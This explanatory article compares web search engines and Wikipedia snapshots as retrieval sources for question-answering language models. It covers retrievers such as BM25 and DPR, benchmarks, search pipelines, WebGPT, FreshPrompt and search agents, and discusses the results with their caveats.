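# Web search or Wikipedia as the knowledge source for language models that answer questions

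## What does it mean to answer from web search or from a Wikipedia snapshot?

A language model can answer factual questions from its parametric knowledge, which is whatever training stored in its weights, or from text that a program finds and puts into the prompt when the question arrives. Researchers call it closed-book answering when the model uses only its weights, and open-book answering when the prompt includes retrieved text. That text usually comes from a Wikipedia snapshot or a commercial search engine. A Wikipedia snapshot is a copy of the encyclopedia saved on a single date, cut into short passages and indexed for retrieval. A commercial search engine covers far more of the web and changes all the time.

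*Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2022) gives "How many episodes in season 2 breaking bad?" as a typical example of a simple test question. A closed-book model writes the number that its training makes most likely, and the user gets no page to check it against. With a Wikipedia snapshot, a program finds a stored passage about the second season and gives it to the model, which reads the number from it. With live search, the program sends the question to a search engine and gets back a ranked list of pages, perhaps the Wikipedia article, an episode guide and a fan site, and the model answers from those.

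All three routes should give the answer 13, because the season finished in 2009 and the count has not changed since. For a series still on the air, the routes can give different answers. The model's weights reflect the counts in its training text, the snapshot has the count from the day it was made, and the search engine supplies whatever count the top-ranked pages give, which may be wrong.

### The retriever and the reader

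The general task is open-domain question answering, which means answering factual questions that come without a document containing the answer. In a reading comprehension test, the system is given the right paragraph and only has to find the answer in it. The open-domain task doesn't require Wikipedia or the web as a source. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) point out in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* that whoever builds the system decides where the evidence comes from.

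In most systems, a retriever finds a handful of passages and a reader produces an answer from them. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) introduced DrQA, the system that made this design standard. Its retriever picked five articles out of roughly five million, and its reader, a neural network, marked the stretch of words most likely to be the answer. In current systems, the reader is a language model that writes an answer instead of marking one in the text.

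Systems separate the retriever from the reader because a reader is far too slow to go through millions of passages for every question. But a reader that relies on the retrieved text cannot recover what the retriever missed. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) reports that accuracy on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test built from Wikipedia paragraphs, fell from above 80% to below 40% once systems had to find the paragraph themselves.

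Retrievers have traditionally chosen passages with BM25, a formula that ranks them by the query words they contain. Rare words add more to a passage's score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the last, and long passages score slightly lower because they contain more words to begin with. An inverted index, which lists the passages where each word occurs, makes the lookup fast. BM25's weakness is that it doesn't account for meaning. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that describes an actor as "portraying the villain Sauron". BM25 treats "bad guy" and "villain" as unrelated.

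A dense retriever compares vectors instead. In DPR, the Dense Passage Retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, one neural network E_Q turns the question q into a list of 768 numbers, and another, E_P, does the same for each passage p. The score is the inner product of the two lists:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

To score a passage, the program multiplies the question's vector and the passage's vector entry by entry and adds up the products. With only two numbers per vector, a question at (2, 1) would score 7 against a passage at (3, 1) and 4 against a passage at (0, 4), so the first passage would rank higher. The method is practical because neither network takes the other's text as input, so the program can compute all the passage vectors in advance and needs only one new vector per question.

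The vectors are useful only after training. For each training question, DPR has one passage p⁺ that answers it and a set of passages p⁻ that do not, and training lowers the loss

L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻) ) ]

which pushes the right passage's score up relative to the wrong ones. For wrong passages, Karpukhin and colleagues mostly reused the right passages of other questions in the same training batch. They added one harder case per question, a passage that BM25 ranked high but that lacked the answer. A thousand training questions were enough to overtake BM25 on one of their development sets.

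### Scores and test questions

Two measures recur throughout this literature. Recall@k measures the retriever's performance and is used here to mean the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer. (Karpukhin and colleagues call it top-k retrieval accuracy.) Exact match measures the whole system's performance. It is the share of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring trivial differences such as capitalization.

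Suppose a test has ten questions. For seven of them, the answer is in the top five passages, so recall@5 is 70%. The reader gives the reference answer for four of the ten, so exact match is 40%. If the reference is "13" and the reader writes "thirteen episodes", that counts as a miss. Exact match can be higher than recall@k, because a language model may answer correctly from its weights when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer.

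Recall@k can overstate how well retrieval works because it counts any passage that contains the answer's words, even if the passage doesn't support the answer. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about how many districts Alabama has, where the answer is seven. A passage saying that Alabama is one of seven states with a certain tax on food would count, though it doesn't help answer the question.

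Both measures need questions with known answers, and four collections supply most of them. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) took real Google queries of eight words or more, kept those with a Wikipedia page among Google's top five results, and had annotators mark the answer on that page. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected some 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then gathered evidence from Bing search results and Wikipedia. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) tests questions that need more than one document. It showed crowd workers pairs of related Wikipedia paragraphs and collected about 113,000 questions that draw on both. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) had annotators turn Wikipedia sentences into 185,445 claims, many of them deliberately altered, and then label each claim as supported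 by Wikipedia, refuted by it or undecidable from it. Three of the four collections take their evidence only from Wikipedia, which biases comparisons with the web toward Wikipedia.

Joshi and colleagues also measured how often the word-matching shortcut fails. Every evidence document in their filtered set contained the answer string, but human checking found that the documents held the facts needed for only 79.7% of questions with Wikipedia evidence and 75.4% of those with web evidence. Recall based on word matching may therefore overstate how often the needed facts were found, by a little more for web pages than for Wikipedia passages.

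To show the gain from dense retrieval, the table compares Karpukhin and colleagues' results for BM25 and DPR on these measures. They trained DPR separately on each set of questions, and both methods searched the same Wikipedia passages.

| Questions | Recall@20, BM25 | Recall@20, DPR | Exact match, BM25 | Exact match, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1% | 78.4% | 32.6% | 41.5% |
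| TriviaQA | 66.9% | 79.4% | 52.4% | 56.8% |
| SQuAD | 68.8% | 63.2% | 38.1% | 29.8% |

On Natural Questions, 19 more points of recall raised exact match by only about 9 points. On SQuAD the order reverses and BM25 does better. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is because annotators wrote the questions with the paragraph in view and reused its words, which favors BM25.

Dense retrievers also have trouble with obscure names. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity. For the rarest entities, BM25 reached a recall@10 of 62.6%, against 55.0% for the best off-the-shelf dense retriever. For the most frequent ones, BM25 reached only 53.8%, against 89.9%. With extra training on rare entities, a dense retriever beat BM25 on those rare entities too, so the weakness seems to come more from the training than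 from the use of vectors.

### How Wikipedia became the standard source

In 2017, Chen and colleagues restricted their system to Wikipedia to make the reading test harder. Earlier systems, such as IBM's DeepQA, combined Wikipedia with databases, dictionaries, news and books, and relied on many sources repeating the same answer. With a single source, the evidence may appear only once, so the system has to read it correctly. Chen and colleagues noted that their method could be switched to other collections, even daily newspapers.

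Researchers kept using Wikipedia for more practical reasons. Piktus, Petroni and colleagues (2021) call these reasons obvious in *The Web Is Your Oyster*: Wikipedia tends to be highly accurate, has a clear structure, and is small enough for testing computationally demanding systems. Volunteers edit it, its articles follow a common format, and anyone can download all of it for free.

The size of the collection mattered most for dense retrieval. DPR represents each of its 21 million passages as a vector of 768 four-byte numbers. Together the vectors take up about 65 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server. But Karpukhin and colleagues needed 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors to compute the vectors and another 8.5 hours to build the index, while an inverted index for BM25 took about half an hour. A laboratory has to do this work only once if the collection never changes.

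DrQA used a snapshot of 21 December 2016 with 5,075,182 articles. Karpukhin and colleagues, following Lee and colleagues, used the snapshot of 20 December 2018. They removed tables, lists and the summary boxes at the top of articles, then cut the remaining text into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. The loss of tables matters because, when the annotators of Natural Questions marked the part of a page that held the answer, 19% of their selections were whole tables.

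*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark that brings together eleven datasets, including the four above. Each dataset had used its own version of Wikipedia or a different collection, so results were hard to compare and researchers had to build an index for each. *KILT* moved them all to the snapshot of 1 August 2019, which has 5.9 million articles. Piktus and colleagues later split that snapshot into 22.2 million passages of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

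Moving the test data to a new snapshot gives a rough idea of how much Wikipedia can change in a few years. For each test item, Petroni and colleagues looked up the supporting text in the new snapshot and dropped the item if the wording of the closest match was too different. They lost 18% of the development and test data on average, excluding the task of linking names to articles. A rewritten sentence was enough to lose an item, so this does not mean that 18% of the facts had changed. Even so, systems tested on different snapshots are drawing on different text.

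### What a search API returns, and what it hides

A program reaches a search engine through a search API, a paid interface that accepts a query and returns ranked results. According to Google's documentation, its Custom Search JSON API, which Lazaridou and colleagues used, returns at most 100 results per query, each with a web address, a title and snippets, which are short extracts that describe the page. Google is retiring this API and, in *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, gives users until 1 January 2027 to move to an alternative. Other services work similarly. In the experiments of *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026), each call to Serper, which supplies Google results, returned ten results, each with a title, a snippet and an address.

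A search API does not give the user the engine's index, which is the full set of pages it could return, or the rules it uses to rank them. If a system that uses a snapshot misses an answer, a researcher can search the stored text to check whether the answer was there. With a search API, the researcher cannot tell whether the page doesn't exist, was never indexed, or ranked too low to be returned. A researcher with a snapshot can also train a dense retriever on question-answer pairs, as Karpukhin and colleagues did, but nobody outside the company can train a commercial engine this way.

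The hidden parts of a search service also change without notice. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) describes a test that sends every search through Tavily, a hosted search service that does not disclose its index, ranking model or freshness policy. The same query can return different snippets, a different order and even different websites on different days. Some of these differences arise because web pages appear, change and disappear, and others because Tavily updates its service, but a user cannot be sure which.

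### Collection, ranking and date

A comparison of web search with a Wikipedia snapshot mixes three differences: the collection of documents, the system that ranks them and the date of the text. Suppose a search engine finds an answer that a dense retriever over the 2018 snapshot misses. Wikipedia may never have covered the matter, the retriever may have ranked the right passage too low, or an editor may have added the fact in 2021. The remedies are, respectively, more documents, a better retriever and a newer snapshot.

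A fair test changes one of these and keeps the others the same. The DPR table above compares two ranking methods on the same passages from the same date. Chen and colleagues also used the same encyclopedia for both methods when they compared DrQA's retriever with Wikipedia's built-in search. On SQuAD questions, the answer appeared in the top five articles 77.8% of the time with DrQA and 62.7% with the built-in search, a difference of 15 points due to the search method.

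A live search engine does not allow this kind of control. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) raises this problem with tests of search agents, which are models that write their own queries, read the results and decide whether to search again. It replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents. Using that collection, Meng (2026) ran five retrievers and three re-rankers (models that reorder a retriever's results) in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* and could attribute the differences in the scores to the ranking.

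Isolating the effect of the collection is harder, because web pages and Wikipedia articles rarely carry the same date. Piktus and colleagues came close with Sphere, a collection of 134 million web pages. They built it from an August 2019 crawl, chosen because it was closest in date to KILT's Wikipedia snapshot, and excluded every page with wikipedia.org in its address. They could then run the same dense retrievers over both collections.

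Dense retrieval generally beats BM25 on Wikipedia, but Piktus and colleagues could not get it to do so overall on Sphere, even with a dense retriever that they had trained partly on web pages. A ranking method that does better on an encyclopedia may not do better on the web, so its advantage has to be measured on each collection.

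## How do search results become an answer?

A language model needs a short text that contains the answer, so a program has to produce one from the search engine's ranked list. The program writes the query, calls the engine, decides whether to open the pages, extracts their text, cuts it into passages, picks the best ones and builds a prompt. If one step drops the text containing the answer, later steps can rarely recover it.

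Lazaridou and colleagues' system is a convenient example because each step is simple. It used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, without extra training.

### Writing the query and calling the engine

Lazaridou and colleagues sent each question to Google exactly as written. That suits the question about *Breaking Bad*, which is like what people already type into Google. It works less well when the answer depends on two facts, as in their test question about how the mother of Yeshahework Yilma was related to the man who was emperor of Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. The question leaves out the emperor's name, Haile Selassie, which a useful page would probably include.

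A model can write the query instead. *Zero-Indexing Internet Search Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the Chinese company 01.AI runs for its customers. A small model determines whether each request needs a search and, if so, writes the keywords. Dates and unfamiliar names can cause problems. A question about the weather needs today's date in the query, but adding "2024" to a query about the best weight-loss method can exclude good pages. The model may also split an unfamiliar company name into separate keywords, and the search engine then returns irrelevant pages. Keywords in the user's language alone may miss part of what the user means.

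Long questions can make a search fail outright. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, had this problem when they built a Google pipeline to compare with their own collection of web text, so they had a model break each question into up to three shorter queries. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, this raised the score on one set of science and mathematics exam questions from 61.8% to 72.5%, but it raised the average over all their benchmarks only from 51.3% to 51.6%. They went back to one query per question because the extra searches cost much more.

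He and colleagues point out that commercial search engines rank pages partly by how often people click on them and how long they stay, so a popular page can outrank a more relevant one. Their system therefore ranks the results again by comparing both the snippet and the full page with the request.

### Snippets or full pages

Answering from the search snippets alone takes the least work, but a snippet is often just long enough to suggest that a page is relevant without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

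*Fetch-then-Explore* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a search agent limited to snippets with one that could also save pages and search inside them. Both were tested on 200 questions from BrowseComp, in which each answer depends on one fact that is very hard to find. With the weakest of three models, the snippet-only agent answered 27.5% of the questions and the other agent answered 44.5%. With the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 62.0% and 70.5%. The snippet-only agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro also searched more, making 101 searches per question compared with 67 for the other agent.

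### Getting the text out

Lazaridou and colleagues took the top 20 pages for each question and extracted the text from their HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display a page. Lyu and colleagues report that many addresses returned request errors, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep programs out) or other access restrictions instead of the page.

A blocked page can do more harm than a missing one if the program saves the text of the CAPTCHA screen as though it were the article. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping any text that contained words such as "cloudflare" (a company that screens visitors for websites) or "captcha". This filter would also remove a real article about CAPTCHAs.

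Better extraction software made little difference. Lyu and colleagues used standard tools that read a page's HTML directly, and also tried Crawl4AI and Jina Reader, which first load the page in a browser. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B with each. MMLU Pro contains exam questions with ten options each, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH contains math competition problems.

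| Text extraction | MMLU Pro | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 39.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% |
| Direct reading of the HTML | 42.8% | 31.9% | 51.6% |
| Crawl4AI | 41.9% | 33.7% | 46.7% |
| Jina Reader | 43.4% | 32.4% | 48.6% |

No tool is consistently the best. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the quality of the extracted text matters less than the number of pages that none of the tools could open, such as those on the study site quizlet.com. If so, programs can read much less of the web than the search engine can find.

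PDF files need separate treatment. Many record each character's position on the page but not the reading order, and a scanned PDF is only a picture. Lyu and colleagues used olmOCR, a model that reads the page as an image. The extra step was worthwhile on GPQA, where PDFs alone gave 34.6% accuracy and web pages alone 31.9%, although that gap is only about 12 of the 448 questions. Many of the PDFs that Google finds are lecture notes and solutions to problem sets.

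Extraction often turns tables into a run of words without rows or columns. The example prompts of Lazaridou and colleagues contain such tables, in evidence that came with the Natural Questions dataset. A table of football rankings begins "Rank Change Team Points Germany 1631 Brazil 1619", without the numbers of the first four ranks. A reader can guess that Germany ranks first because it is listed first. The summary box for the British sitcom *Mum* is more misleading because it has lost the number of series. It reads "No. of series No. of episodes 12", so a model that needs the number of series could easily answer 12.

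### Passages and their ranking

The 20 pages for each question averaged 2,056 words, or about 41,000 words in total. Gopher could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so Lazaridou and colleagues cut the pages into six-sentence paragraphs. At 20 words per sentence, that would give roughly 340 paragraphs per question.

Cutting text into passages can separate a fact from its subject. In another of their example prompts, the question is where *The Glass Castle* was filmed, but the only evidence is a passage that doesn't name the film: "Principal photography began on May 20, 2016, in Welch, West Virginia." DPR's Wikipedia passages are less prone to this problem because each one starts with its article's title.

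To rank the paragraphs, Lazaridou and colleagues used TF-IDF, an older relative of BM25. It represents a text as a vector with one entry per word. The entry is high if the word is frequent in that text and rare in the others. The program then computes the cosine similarity between question q and paragraph p,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

which is the inner product of the two vectors divided by their lengths, so that a long paragraph gains nothing from its length alone. The 50 highest-scoring paragraphs went on to the next step. As with BM25, a paragraph that answers the question in other words can be missed.

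Lyu and colleagues cut their pages into longer pieces of up to 512 words and ranked them with Contriever, a dense retriever. Taking the best piece from each page and keeping the pages in Google's order gave an average score of 51.1%. Pooling the pieces from all the pages and ranking them all with Contriever gave 51.3%, so Google's order added almost nothing once Google had chosen the pages.

A stronger re-ranker helped only a little more. When Llama graded each piece for helpfulness from 1 to 10, the average rose to 51.5%. Lyu and colleagues then tried an artificial re-ranker that was given the correct answer and picked the pieces that made that answer most probable. Even this reached only 48.2% on MMLU Pro, compared with 42.8% for the normal pipeline. All the pieces came from at most ten pages, and re-ranking can't add facts that are missing from those pages.

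To extract text in the 01.AI system, a program tags each segment of a page, and a model with 9 billion parameters outputs only the tags of the relevant segments. This is faster than having the model write out the text. It should also prevent misquotation, because the wording comes straight from the page.

### Building the prompt

Lazaridou and colleagues started each prompt with 15 worked examples, each containing an evidence paragraph, a question and its answer. They then added one retrieved paragraph and the new question. Results were worse on every dataset when the question came before the evidence, which put more text between the question and the place for the answer. Lyu and colleagues put three passages into one prompt, with the most relevant one last, closest to the question.

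With only one paragraph per prompt, the model cannot combine facts from two pages. If one page names Yilma's mother and another describes the emperor's family, no single prompt contains both. The separate prompts also produce many different answers, so the system needs a rule for choosing among them.

### Choosing among 200 answers

For each of the 50 paragraphs, Gopher produced four answers by random sampling, which picks likely words more often but doesn't always pick the most likely one. That gave 200 candidates per question. Lazaridou and colleagues compared four scoring rules for choosing the final answer.

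The simplest rule is to choose the candidate with the highest answer probability, p(a | q, pᵢ). This is the probability the model gives to answer a after reading question q and paragraph pᵢ.

A second rule adds up the support for an answer across paragraphs and gives more weight to the relevant ones:

p(a | q) = Σᵢ p(pᵢ | q) · p(a | q, pᵢ)

The weight p(pᵢ | q) is the paragraph's TF-IDF similarity to the question, scaled so that the weights add up to 1.

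These two rules can disagree. Suppose there are two paragraphs, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and two candidate answers.

| | Paragraph 1 (weight 0.6) | Paragraph 2 (weight 0.4) | Best single score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

B has the highest single score, 0.9 from paragraph 2, but A has the higher weighted sum, with 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46 compared with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B.

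The third rule is the noisy channel, a method that reverses the direction of the prediction. It asks how probable the question is, given the paragraph and the answer. Suppose a paragraph says that season 5 of *Breaking Bad* had 16 episodes. A model asked about season 2 might well answer 16, because that is the only count in the text. But someone who started from that paragraph and the answer 16 would be unlikely to ask about season 2, so the noisy channel should give this candidate a low score. Lazaridou and colleagues print the rule as

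p(a, q | pᵢ) = p(q | a, pᵢ) · p(a | pᵢ) / p(q | pᵢ)

The two sides of this equation do not match, because the numerator on the right already equals the left side. By Bayes' rule, dividing that numerator by p(q | pᵢ) gives p(a | q, pᵢ), the quantity in the first rule. The two rules can still give different results in practice because the system estimated the factors separately, using a smaller 7-billion-parameter model for everything except the answer probability.

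The division doesn't affect the ranking of answers from the same paragraph, but it can change which answer wins when they come from different paragraphs. In the example, suppose the question has probability 0.02 given paragraph 1 and 0.005 given paragraph 2. Without the division, A scores 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 and B scores 0.005 × 0.9 = 0.0045, so A wins. With it, the scores are again 0.7 and 0.9, so B wins. It is unclear from the printed formula whether the experiments used the division.

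The last rule, called a product of experts, multiplies all of these probabilities together, including the paragraph weight. Lazaridou and colleagues tuned how much each one counts on a tenth of the data. A single very low probability can make a candidate lose, so the winner has to score reasonably well on all of them.

The product of experts beat the answer probability alone on all four test sets. On Natural Questions, the answer probability alone did worse when the number of paragraphs passed a certain point. Every extra paragraph is another chance for a confident wrong answer, and Lazaridou and colleagues suspect that the model gives too much probability to anything it can copy from the text. The weighted sum was the weakest of the three more elaborate rules. The researchers attribute this to its weights, since sharing words with the question is a poor sign that a paragraph answers it.

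### WebGPT and learning to browse

The pipeline described so far runs in a fixed order, and the model does not choose which pages the program opens. A few months earlier, OpenAI had tried a design that let the model choose its own actions. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, the visible part of the current page and a summary of its past actions. It replied with one command, such as searching Bing, clicking a link, scrolling, finding words on the page or quoting from it. Each step started with a fresh prompt, so the model had no record of earlier steps except the summary and the saved quotations.

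Browsing ended when the model gave the command to stop, reached its limit of actions (100 in the tests) or had collected the maximum total length of quotations. The model then wrote its answer from only the question and the quotations, so it had in effect chosen its own passages and could no longer use facts it had read but not quoted. If a page timed out or had an unreadable format, the browser showed an error message and the model could try another page.

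GPT-3 could not use the browser commands, so Nakano and colleagues first trained it to imitate people. They collected about 6,200 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions, each taking around 15 minutes. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by models. They checked whether each claim was common knowledge or had support in a reliable quotation, but did not research the facts themselves. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer.

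The best system produced 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. Choosing the best of 64 also worked better than using the reward model for further training. People preferred the chosen answers to the imitation-only model's answers 68% of the time, and preferred the further-trained model's answers to them 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that separate attempts visit many more websites, and that a search is easier to judge after it has finished. The percentages measure preference for paragraph-long explanations, so they are weak evidence of accuracy on short factual questions.

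### FreshPrompt and dated snippets

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FRESHLLMS*, went back to a single search and a single model call with their method, FreshPrompt. They left the 50-paragraph method out of their comparison because so many calls per question were too expensive. FreshPrompt also sends the question to Google verbatim, but it doesn't open any pages. It takes the snippets of the ordinary results and other items on the results page, such as the answer box at the top, facts from Google's database, related questions, and answers from question-and-answer sites.

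FreshPrompt turns each item in the search results into a record with five fields: the source, the date, the title, the snippet and the words Google highlighted. It sorts the records from oldest to newest, so that the latest information comes just before the question. Five worked examples at the start of the prompt show the model how to reason about which evidence is relevant and current. On questions about recent facts, GPT-4 did far better with FreshPrompt than without it.

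Sorting by date had little effect. In a version with only the snippets, GPT-4 scored 74.8% with date order and 74.0% with Google's order, a difference of four questions out of 500. Date order may even do harm when a question is about a distant event. With GPT-4 the prompt holds ten records, and when there are more, FreshPrompt drops the oldest, which could include the best source. Vu and colleagues also note that the method makes only one search per question and relies on features that other search engines may not have.

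### Search agents

Most current search agents again let the model control the search, now over far more steps. They usually use the ReAct loop, in which the model writes some reasoning and then either calls a tool or gives its final answer. If it calls a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the history and returns the history to the model. For the question about Yilma's mother, an agent could search for her name, then identify the emperor, and then look for a page that connects the two.

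In the agent that Liu and colleagues propose, the search tool returns snippets from Google through Serper. The fetch tool downloads a page, converts its HTML or PDF to plain text and saves the whole text in a folder for that question. The model receives only the file's name and length, so a long page takes up no more of the prompt than a short one. The grep tool finds a word or pattern in one or all of the saved pages and shows the lines around each match. The read tool returns up to 200 lines from one page. The agent stops when the model answers or has used 300 turns. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent saved about 11 pages per BrowseComp question and looked inside them 11 or 12 times.

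Many other agents use a tool that returns only an extract or a summary of a page when they open it. The model may not yet know which fact it will need, and it has to fetch the page again to recover anything left out. Liu and colleagues kept the search tool the same and changed only how the agent read pages. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 64.0% of the questions when another model summarized each page on opening, 66.0% when the agent could search inside one open page at a time, and 70.5% when it kept every page. The gap between the last two methods is nine questions out of 200, and each figure is the best of three runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. But the three methods ranked in the same order for all three models tested, so chance is a less likely explanation.

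Another test limited grep to one saved page at a time. With the weakest model, accuracy fell from 44.5% to 39.5%, and the agent made about eight more searches per question. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent goes back to the search engine when it can't find something in the pages it already has. But the drop is large for a feature that the agent had used on only 7.5% of the questions, so some of it may be chance.

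Developers can also pay a provider to run the whole search loop. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documents a service that lets its Claude models search the web. A developer adds the tool to a request and can limit the number of searches and which websites Claude uses. Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers and may pause a long one. The developer then sends the unfinished response back so that Claude can continue. In newer versions, Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they enter the prompt. This saves space in the prompt, but a badly written filter could remove the answer before the model reads it.

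The service handles some of the failures described above but can make them harder to notice. According to an earlier version of the documentation, also titled *web search tool*, a failed search still returns the code for a successful request, with the error inside the response. A program that checks only the code would treat the search as successful. The errors Anthropic lists include too many requests, a query that is too long and reaching the search limit. When a search succeeds, the developer gets each page's address, title and age, but the content is encrypted. Citations quote at most 150 characters of a source, so a developer has to open the page to check the context, and the page may have changed since the search.

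## Does a search engine find answers as well as a dense retriever over Wikipedia?

On the standard question sets, Google finds the answer about as often as a dense retriever over Wikipedia does. Lazaridou and colleagues compared the two directly in an early test of Gopher with search results. On Natural Questions, the 50 paragraphs they kept from Google's results contained the answer to 85.0% of the questions, compared with 84% for DPR's top 50 passages. On HotpotQA, where each question draws on two documents, Google's recall@20 was 50.1%, slightly below the 52.1% reached by MDR, a dense retriever built for such questions.

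These near-ties are a good result for Google, because DPR and MDR had both learned from training questions in the same datasets. Google received each question as written and was not tuned for these datasets.

Small differences in these figures mean little, though. Google chose only the 20 pages, and word matching then chose the paragraphs, so an answer on one of those pages counted as a miss for Google if its paragraph ranked 51st or lower. The six-sentence paragraphs are also probably a little longer than DPR's 100-word passages, which would favor Google because longer passages are more likely to contain the answer. Some HotpotQA questions have the answer "no", a word that could appear in almost any paragraph.

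### What Gopher gained from Google

The table shows Gopher's scores without search, with Google, and with the evidence passage that each dataset provides. The last column shows the best published result that Lazaridou and colleagues cite for each dataset. Scores are exact match for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and accuracy for FEVER, where the model labels claims, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions.

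| Questions | No search | Google | Correct passage supplied | Best published system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8% | 38.4% | 61.7% | 51.4% |
| HotpotQA | 21.2% | 30.3% | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| FEVER | 44.5% | 57.2% | 66.6% | 73.2% |
| StrategyQA | 61.0% | 66.2% | 80.4% | 63.6% |

Google's results helped on all four datasets. Gopher made 200 attempts at each question in the Google test, so the researchers also sampled 200 closed-book answers and kept the most probable one. The extra attempts alone therefore don't explain the gains.

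Reading many paragraphs mattered a lot. With a single Google paragraph and a single answer, Gopher scored 23.1% on Natural Questions, compared with 21.7% for a single closed-book answer. On StrategyQA, the scores were 61.1% and 61.0%. The gain was large only on FEVER, from 44.5% to 52.2%.

Search helped least on StrategyQA, perhaps because its questions combine unrelated facts. For example, answering "Could a sloth hypothetically watch an entire episode of Scrubs underwater?" requires knowing how long a sloth can hold its breath and how long an episode lasts. Probably no web page discusses both, so sending the whole question to Google is a poor way to find either fact. When Gopher received the relevant facts directly, it answered 80.4% of the StrategyQA questions correctly.

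### Why equal recall did not bring equal accuracy

A system by Gautier Izacard and Edouard Grave that retrieves passages from Wikipedia scored 51.4% on Natural Questions, 13 points higher than Gopher with Google, which scored 38.4%. DPR's own reader, which is far smaller than Gopher, also did better, at 41.5%. Since Google's recall was as good as DPR's, Gopher's lower score must come mostly from what happened after retrieval.

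One cause seems to be the choice among candidate answers. Gopher scored 61.7% when given only the correct passage, but 32.7% with 50 Google paragraphs and the same simple rule for choosing an answer. More elaborate scoring raised this to 38.4%, but many of the chosen answers still came from wrong paragraphs.

Another figure supports this explanation. On Natural Questions, 89.4% of Gopher's answers appeared word for word in the evidence. At most 38.4% of all its answers were correct, so at least half were copied from a retrieved paragraph but didn't match the reference.

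Some of those misses may have been right answers in the wrong form. In one of the example prompts, the reference answer for where *The Glass Castle* was filmed is "in Welch, West Virginia". If that were the only accepted answer, a model that left out the "in" would score zero under exact match. Gopher had 15 examples to learn the expected form from, while a fine-tuned system, which is trained further on the dataset, sees tens of thousands. Such mismatches would also help explain why Gopher missed 38% of the questions even when given the right passage.

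A search engine can find answers as well as a dense retriever and still be part of a less accurate system. The 13-point gap on Natural Questions comes mainly from differences between the reader models, so it is not evidence that Wikipedia is the better source.

### A small model with search against a large one without

Lazaridou and colleagues also gave Google's results to smaller models from Gopher's family. On Natural Questions, a 7-billion-parameter model needed only five paragraphs to beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher working closed-book. The smaller model generated four answers per paragraph, which gave 20 candidates to choose from. They conclude that searching the internet is "worth more than 273 billion parameters".

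With all 50 paragraphs, even a 1-billion-parameter model beat closed-book Gopher on Natural Questions. Gopher had to recall facts stored during training, while the small model had to find a name or a date in a short text, which takes much less capacity. The small models with search also did better for the same amount of computing per question, although that count excludes the work on Google's servers.

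This advantage did not carry over to FEVER and StrategyQA, which require the model to reason about the evidence. Without search, the smaller models scored about the same as random guessing on both, and search mostly helped models with at least 7 billion parameters. Retrieval can supply facts that a model hasn't stored, but the model benefits little if it can't reason from them.

These results don't show that the web was a better source than Wikipedia would have been. To test that, the researchers would have had to run Gopher on DPR's passages with the same prompt and scoring, and they reported no such run. Their appendix compares Google with DPR only on recall for Natural Questions, after language models had re-ranked the Google paragraphs. The gain from 25.8% to 38.4% therefore reflects the value of retrieved text in general, and a Wikipedia snapshot might have helped Gopher as much.

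### How Natural Questions favors both sides

The near-tie on Natural Questions also depends on how Kwiatkowski and colleagues chose the questions. They used only real Google queries that returned a Wikipedia page in the top five results.

This helps Google because its engine handles such questions every day, in the words its users chose. It also means that Google had already found a relevant-looking page for every question before the test began, so the dataset is unlikely to include queries for which Google returned nothing useful. Another engine, or Google with questions from another source, might do worse.

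Keeping only queries with a Wikipedia page near the top of the search results favors Wikipedia. Real users ask about opening hours, software errors, local events and many other things that an encyclopedia doesn't cover. The selection removed most of these queries, so the web's main advantage, its wider coverage, can barely affect the scores. For the remaining queries, the reference answer comes from a Wikipedia article and often keeps its wording, so a system that reads Wikipedia is more likely to match it exactly.

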